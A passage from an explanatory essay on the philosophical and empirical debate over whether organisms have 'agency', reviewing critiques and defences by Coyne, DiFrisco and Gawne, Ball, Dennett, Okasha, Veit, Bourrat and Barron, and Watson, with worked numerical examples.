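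Mutation and selection could have produced the plant's ability to respond in this way, even though they did not produce the difference between the two sets of seedlings. Suppose each year's weather matches the previous year's 80% of the time. A seedling with large roots leaves 6 offspring in a dry year and 3 in a wet one, while a seedling with small roots leaves 3 and 5. After a dry year, large roots then average 5.4 offspring and small roots 3.4. After a wet year, large roots average 3.6 and small roots 4.6. Selection would favour plants that give their seedlings larger roots only after a drought. But if one year's weather did not help predict the next, and wet and dry years were equally common, seedlings would do best with large roots whatever conditions their parents had experienced (4.5 offspring against 4). The explanation by selection therefore predicts that biologists should find the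 response where droughts tend to last, a prediction that does not follow from attributing agency to the plant.

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne attacks the 2022 paper in *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms* (2024), a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He thinks "agency" is a new name for the *norm of reaction*, the range of forms that organisms with the same genes develop in different conditions. For example, cats grow thicker fur in winter because selection favoured cats that responded to cold this way. Coyne admits that the *Polygonum* result looks like agency, but he considers it an exception and says such changes almost never last more than two or three generations.

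The gap in explaining traits is easier to assess, because researchers have since tested one explanation for it. Comparisons between relatives suggest genetic differences account for 40% to 70% of the variation in people's body mass index. Yet researchers who combined data on 700,000 people could trace only 6% of the variation to particular places in the genome. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh think this points to a more fundamental problem with looking for genes. Coyne thinks most of the relevant variants are too rare, or have effects too small, to show up. If a thousand variants each accounted for 0.05% of the variation, together they would account for half of it, but a study that could only detect effects above 0.1% would find none of them. If Coyne is right, the gap should shrink as studies get larger, and he reports that for height it has almost disappeared.

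On new traits, Sultan, Moczek and Walsh point to *Polypterus*, a fish with lungs. When researchers raised some on land, the fish changed how they walked on their fins, and their skeletons changed in ways that resemble the fossils of the first land vertebrates. Coyne suggests that the ancestors of *Polypterus* may have evolved to cross land between drying ponds, or that the struggle to move reshaped the fish's bones. The experiment shows that a body can produce a coordinated change before any gene for it has spread, but it does not show that land vertebrates evolved that way. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh also overstate the case when they say that all attempts to explain complex new traits by one helpful mutation at a time have failed. Nilsson and Pelger calculated, with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that a patch of light-sensitive cells could evolve into an eye with a lens in about 400,000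 generations.

### A concept without a research program?

The most detailed critique is DiFrisco and Gawne's *Biological agency* (2025), in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. They argue that in organisms without complex nervous systems, goal-directedness is simply adaptation, and that biologists need to explain it by natural selection and feedback mechanisms rather than use it as an explanation.

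Their example is a healing wound. Biologists explain healing by the signals that control clotting, inflammation, cell division and the growth of new skin, and they can block one signal to see which stage fails. Saying that a cut closes because the body is an agent with the goal of healing doesn't explain why some wounds stay open or why a tumour sometimes grows instead. Biologists also can't test this explanation in the same way, because they can't remove the body's agency and leave everything else in place.

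DiFrisco and Gawne make the same objection to the claim that an organism "as a whole" regulates its parts. An experimenter can heat a yeast cell or delete one of its proteins, but cannot change the whole cell without changing one of its parts or properties. So no experiment can show that the whole was responsible and the parts were not. Properties of the whole can still matter. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane belongs to the cell and not to any one protein, and it opens and closes the protein channels in the membrane. But biologists discovered this by changing the voltage and watching the channels, without needing to call the cell an agent.

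*E. coli* prefers glucose, and switches on its genes for digesting lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is present. DiFrisco and Gawne would rather call this multistability than choice. A multistable system has several stable states and can move between them. Some chemical mixtures also switch between patterns, depending on their surroundings and present state, so if switching were enough for choice, these mixtures would be choosing too.

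Advocates of agency therefore add nothing if they give an organism the same goals that selection would lead one to expect. If they give it different goals, they need a case in which those goals predict something that selection and mechanism do not. Mayflies that lay their eggs on cars don't provide one, because the explanation is that selection adapted their eyes to a world without cars. DiFrisco and Gawne do accept that people have goals of another kind. A person can decide to win at chess, a goal that need not have anything to do with survival or reproduction, and can tell an investigator about it.

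Organisms may seem like agents because people readily see intentions in moving things. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a door. Most viewers described the shapes as characters who chased, bullied or helped one another. Since people see intentions even in triangles, the impression that a bacterium is trying to do something is weak evidence that it is.

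### Something to explain, like melting

The science writer Philip Ball replies in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that the critique rests on a category error. He says agency is something that mechanism and selection explain, not an alternative to them, just as the motion of molecules explains the melting of ice without making the melting unreal. Selection gave organisms goals in the same way that it gave them eyes, and biologists who know that eyes are adaptive still have to study optics.

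Ball also interprets the film of the triangles differently. Heider and Simmel moved the shapes to suggest a story, so viewers were right that there were purposes behind the movements, but they attributed those purposes to the shapes instead of the filmmakers.

Ball's main example is a fox that sees a hare. Adaptation explains why foxes chase hares, but not whether this fox will chase this one. That depends on how hungry it is, whether it has cubs, and how good it thinks its chances are. Ball wants a theory of agency to explain how organisms combine such factors and settle conflicts between their goals. DiFrisco and Gawne could agree with all of this about foxes, because they never said that selection alone explains behaviour. They leave the details to the study of mechanisms. They disagree with Ball about whether one theory could cover both foxes and much simpler things.

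Ball thinks it could, and says that a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) pursues a bacterium just as a fox pursues a hare, with simpler feedback between sensing and movement. But phages can't propel themselves, and they drift until they bump into a cell. A white blood cell, which does crawl after bacteria, would have been a better example. The mistake illustrates the critics' worry, because describing the phage as a pursuer wrongly implies that it can steer.

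The comparison with melting also sets a standard for a concept of agency. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about as much heat as warming the resulting water from 0 °C to 80 °C, and the temperature stays the same while the ice melts. Physicists can measure this, and parts of their theory of such changes apply to magnets as well as to fluids. Biologists have not found comparable regularities that hold for everything they might call an agent. Ball could fairly answer that people talked about melting long before anyone measured it.

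Sultan has also responded, telling Quanta Magazine that there is nothing "spooky" about agency. She regards it as a physical capacity that organisms have without any conscious desire or intention, and she considers its widespread existence a testable hypothesis. It is testable by her definition, since *Polygonum* would have failed one test if the seedlings of drought-stressed plants had grown the same roots as the others. But a biologist who talks only about norms of reaction, and counts the parents' surroundings among the conditions, also expects the larger roots. Okasha says in the same article that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for this kind of flexibility. The experiments confirm that organisms have the capacity Sultan describes, but they do not show that calling it agency explains more than norms of reaction do.

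### Treating things as agents

Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about goals without first settling what really has them. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the *physical stance* when we predict from its material and the laws of physics. We take the *design stance* when we assume it will do what it is for, as we do with alarm clocks, and the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) quotes Dennett's method for the intentional stance. We work out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

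Someone predicting a hare's next move from the physical stance would have to know the state of millions of neurons. From the intentional stance, they would only need to know that the hare wants to escape, can see a fox on its left and knows of a gap in the hedge on its right. Dennett thought that when such predictions keep succeeding, the patterns they rely on are real. He also thought that a thermostat and a human being differ only in how complicated their patterns are. On this view, it is often a mistake to ask whether something is really an agent or only behaves like one.

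The stance can also make wrong predictions, and these are informative. Someone who assumes that *E. coli* wants food will not expect Adler's mutants to swim towards galactose, which they cannot digest. One could defend the stance by saying that the cells falsely believe galactose is food, but with enough false beliefs the stance can fit any behaviour.

Okasha is more cautious than Dennett. He accepts that biologists can learn something by treating organisms *as if* they were agents, but the organisms' traits must work towards a single overall goal, and their behaviour should be flexible. Biologists need evidence to decide whether the description is worth using in a given case. Veit explains that Okasha also distinguishes treating the products of selection as agents, which can be useful, from treating selection itself as an agent, "Mother Nature". Okasha thinks biologists should give up the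 second practice because it suggests that evolution always makes things better.

A simple case shows how that can mislead. Suppose that in a field of short plants each one leaves 10 seeds. A tall mutant shades its neighbours and leaves 12, even though growing a thick stem uses energy, so tall plants spread. Once every plant is tall, none gets more light than the others, but all still have to grow thick stems, and each leaves 8. A short plant among them would leave only 5, so the population stays tall. A sensible Mother Nature would not choose to cut each plant's seeds from 10 to 8, but the result is easy to understand if we treat each plant as if it were trying to outdo its neighbours.

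Veit thinks that even the first kind of agential thinking does more harm than its users realise. He defines it as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal. His best example comes from *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the bacterium that Barnett and colleagues used in their experiment on switching. Biologists called the mutants that live in its mats without helping to build them "cheats". These multiply until the mat collapses, so a group of cells seemed obviously better off without them. But cheats can also swim away from a doomed mat, and their descendants can start new ones. In 2014 Hammerschmidt and colleagues found that groups whose life cycle included cheats did better than groups from which the experimenters removed them.

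Something similar happened with *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather when starving, and some of them become spores. One strain could make spores only when mixed with other strains, and it undermined their cooperation. It later mutated into a type that could make spores on its own and outcompeted the rest. The biologist Corina Tarnita has proposed replacing "cooperators" and "cheats" with "producers" and "non-producers", to avoid assuming in advance who is harming whom.

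These cases show that a moral label can make a good hypothesis look absurd. They are weaker evidence that the label held research back, because Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr, who proposed in 2010 that the mutants might found new groups, also called them cheats. Veit admits it is hard to tell beforehand whether treating something as an agent will help or mislead. Other biologists would keep the practice but regulate it. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* defends it for the study of genes whose interests conflict with those of other genes in the same organism, as with the X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y.

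### Moving the parts around

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, think much of the confusion comes from treating two questions as one, though their answers can differ: whether a thing is a candidate for having goals, and whether talking about goals helps explain what it does.

To answer the first question, they propose a thought experiment in which we move the thing to a random place elsewhere in its normal surroundings. If it can keep itself going and reproduce for some time, it is a candidate. If it can do so only when fitted back into a particular position in a larger system, any goals probably belong to that system.

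A cell would generally not copy a single human gene moved to a random spot in its nucleus, because copying starts only at certain DNA sites and the gene would usually not include one. Outside the nucleus, the gene would also go unrepaired, and the cell might destroy it as foreign DNA.

A *retrotransposon* is a stretch of DNA that can spread within a genome. The cell makes an RNA copy of it, an enzyme turns the RNA back into DNA, and the new DNA is inserted elsewhere in the genome. Some retrotransposons carry the genes for the enzymes they need, so they pass the test, at least inside a cell. Others rely on enzymes that the first kind encodes, so they pass only when those enzymes are present.

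An organ such as the liver fails the test because it would die unless a surgeon reconnected its blood supply. A honey bee colony passes, because beekeepers often move whole hives and the colonies keep growing and can split to form new ones.

Whether something passes the test depends on what counts as its normal surroundings, and Bourrat and Barron concede that this choice is partly arbitrary. Miniature organs grown in a laboratory can survive outside a body, but they fail if their surroundings are the laboratory as a whole, because they would not last long on a random shelf.

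The test is better at ruling out parts than at identifying agents. A single worker bee does badly on it because she soon dies without her colony and rarely reproduces, although she can learn which flowers have nectar. A retrotransposon passes, although it can do nothing except get copied. One of Bedau's clay crystals would go on growing and splitting if moved to another part of the pool, and it is excluded only because Bourrat and Barron limit the test to biological systems. They use the word "candidate" deliberately, though, and do not try to decide which candidates really have goals.

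Their second question is about usefulness. A full account of how the heart works would fill a book, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is often all that anyone needs. Goal talk can also suggest what to look for next. Bourrat and Barron give examples of all four combinations:

| | Explanation without goals | Explanation with goals |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate for goals | How bacteria regulate their genes | A cheetah hunts in order to get food |
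| Not a candidate | The steps of a biochemical pathway | A gene "tries" to make more copies of itself |

A short description of an organism's goal can be wrong as well as incomplete. Biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve their queen and raise her offspring, but later found that the workers collectively control the queen. Their mistake was choosing the wrong goal, not treating bees as agents, since one can just as easily describe the workers as trying to control her. The goal they chose fitted their observations well enough that they missed the details that would have corrected it.

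Sultan and Ball might say this approach gives them most of what they want, because it allows that some living things may be goal-directed in a sense compatible with physics. DiFrisco and Gawne might say the same, because Bourrat and Barron hold that a full explanation could in principle leave goals out.

### Getting worse in order to get better

If agency is a real property, it should be possible to measure how much of it something has. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) proposes looking at whether a whole can do something that its parts could not do if each acted for itself. The sign of this is that the whole gives up its parts' short-term gains to reach a better state later.

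In a simple example, four cells, A, B, C and D, can each be on or off. Strong links join A to B and C to D, and weak links join A and B to each of C and D. A strong link scores +3 if its two cells match and −3 if they differ, and a weak link scores +1 or −1 in the same way. At the start, A and B are on and C and D are off, so both strong links score +3, all four weak links score −1, and the total is 2.

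If all four cells were on, the total would be 10. But if C switches on first, the sum of its own links falls from 1 to −1, so C is worse off, and the group's total falls from 2 to 0. The total rises to 10 only when D also switches on. If every cell switches only when doing so immediately improves its own score, the group stays at 2. A group that can get through this temporary drop reaches 10, and on Watson's proposal it is more of an agent than its cells are.

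Two observers who agree about the links will calculate the same scores, whereas they might disagree if they judged by eye whether something looks purposeful. The method also doesn't require an outside standard of success, since "better" is defined by the parts' own links. Watson draws on models of learning in networks, in which experience changes the connections between parts. If C and D had often switched together in the past, a stronger connection between them might make them do so again, and the group would no longer have to go through the dip.

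But a system can get through a dip for other reasons. A marble rolling fast enough will climb a ridge and drop into a deeper hollow on the far side. The Avida lineage that evolved a counter also got through a slight loss of fitness, but only by luck. To show that a group of cells can do this reliably, a researcher would have to start the group from many different states and compare it with one whose cells switch at random equally often. It would also be hard to know which links exist in living tissue and how much each one counts.

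Even a high score would not settle the dispute, because DiFrisco and Gawne could accept that the group gets through dips, trace that ability to its connections, and explain the connections by selection. The score would then measure something real, but it would still have to help predict something else.

### What would count as evidence?

Coyne says he would take notice if organisms had evolved a way to adapt to changes that could not conceivably have happened to their ancestors, and he knows of no such case. This is a reasonable test, but a single success would not be enough to show agency, because a general rule can cope with a new situation without it. Coyne mentions that a goat without front legs may learn to walk on its hind legs, and that its bones, muscles and tendons change to suit. He attributes this to selection among injured ancestors, but it might just as well be a by-product of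 growth rules that evolved in four-legged goats, such as building up bone where the load is heaviest.

A pattern across many cases would be more convincing. Researchers could measure how well 20 plant species adjust to drought, shade and damage, and combine the results into one score for each species. They could then expose the plants to an artificial chemical that none of their ancestors encountered. If the scores predicted recovery more accurately than knowledge of each species' particular mechanisms and evolutionary history, biologists would have a reason to treat agency as a single property that plants have to different degrees. If a species' success with drought did not help predict its success with the chemical, "agency" would be a collective name for separate adaptations.

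No such result exists. Quanta Magazine says there is no proper theory of agency yet that could guide research, and quotes Henry Potter, who thinks the way forward is to develop measurements of agency's different dimensions.

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that some animals act to achieve goals. The devaluation test that Adams and Dickinson used can tell a rat that presses a lever to get food from one that presses out of habit. So "it is pressing for the food" is more than a convenient description, because it can be true of an animal at one time and false of the same animal later. Its pressing for the food is compatible with a complete explanation in terms of neurons, just as melting is compatible with one in terms of molecules.

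Nobody has an equally good test for plants. The closest test for bacteria is Adler's experiment, in which mutants kept swimming towards a sugar they could not use.
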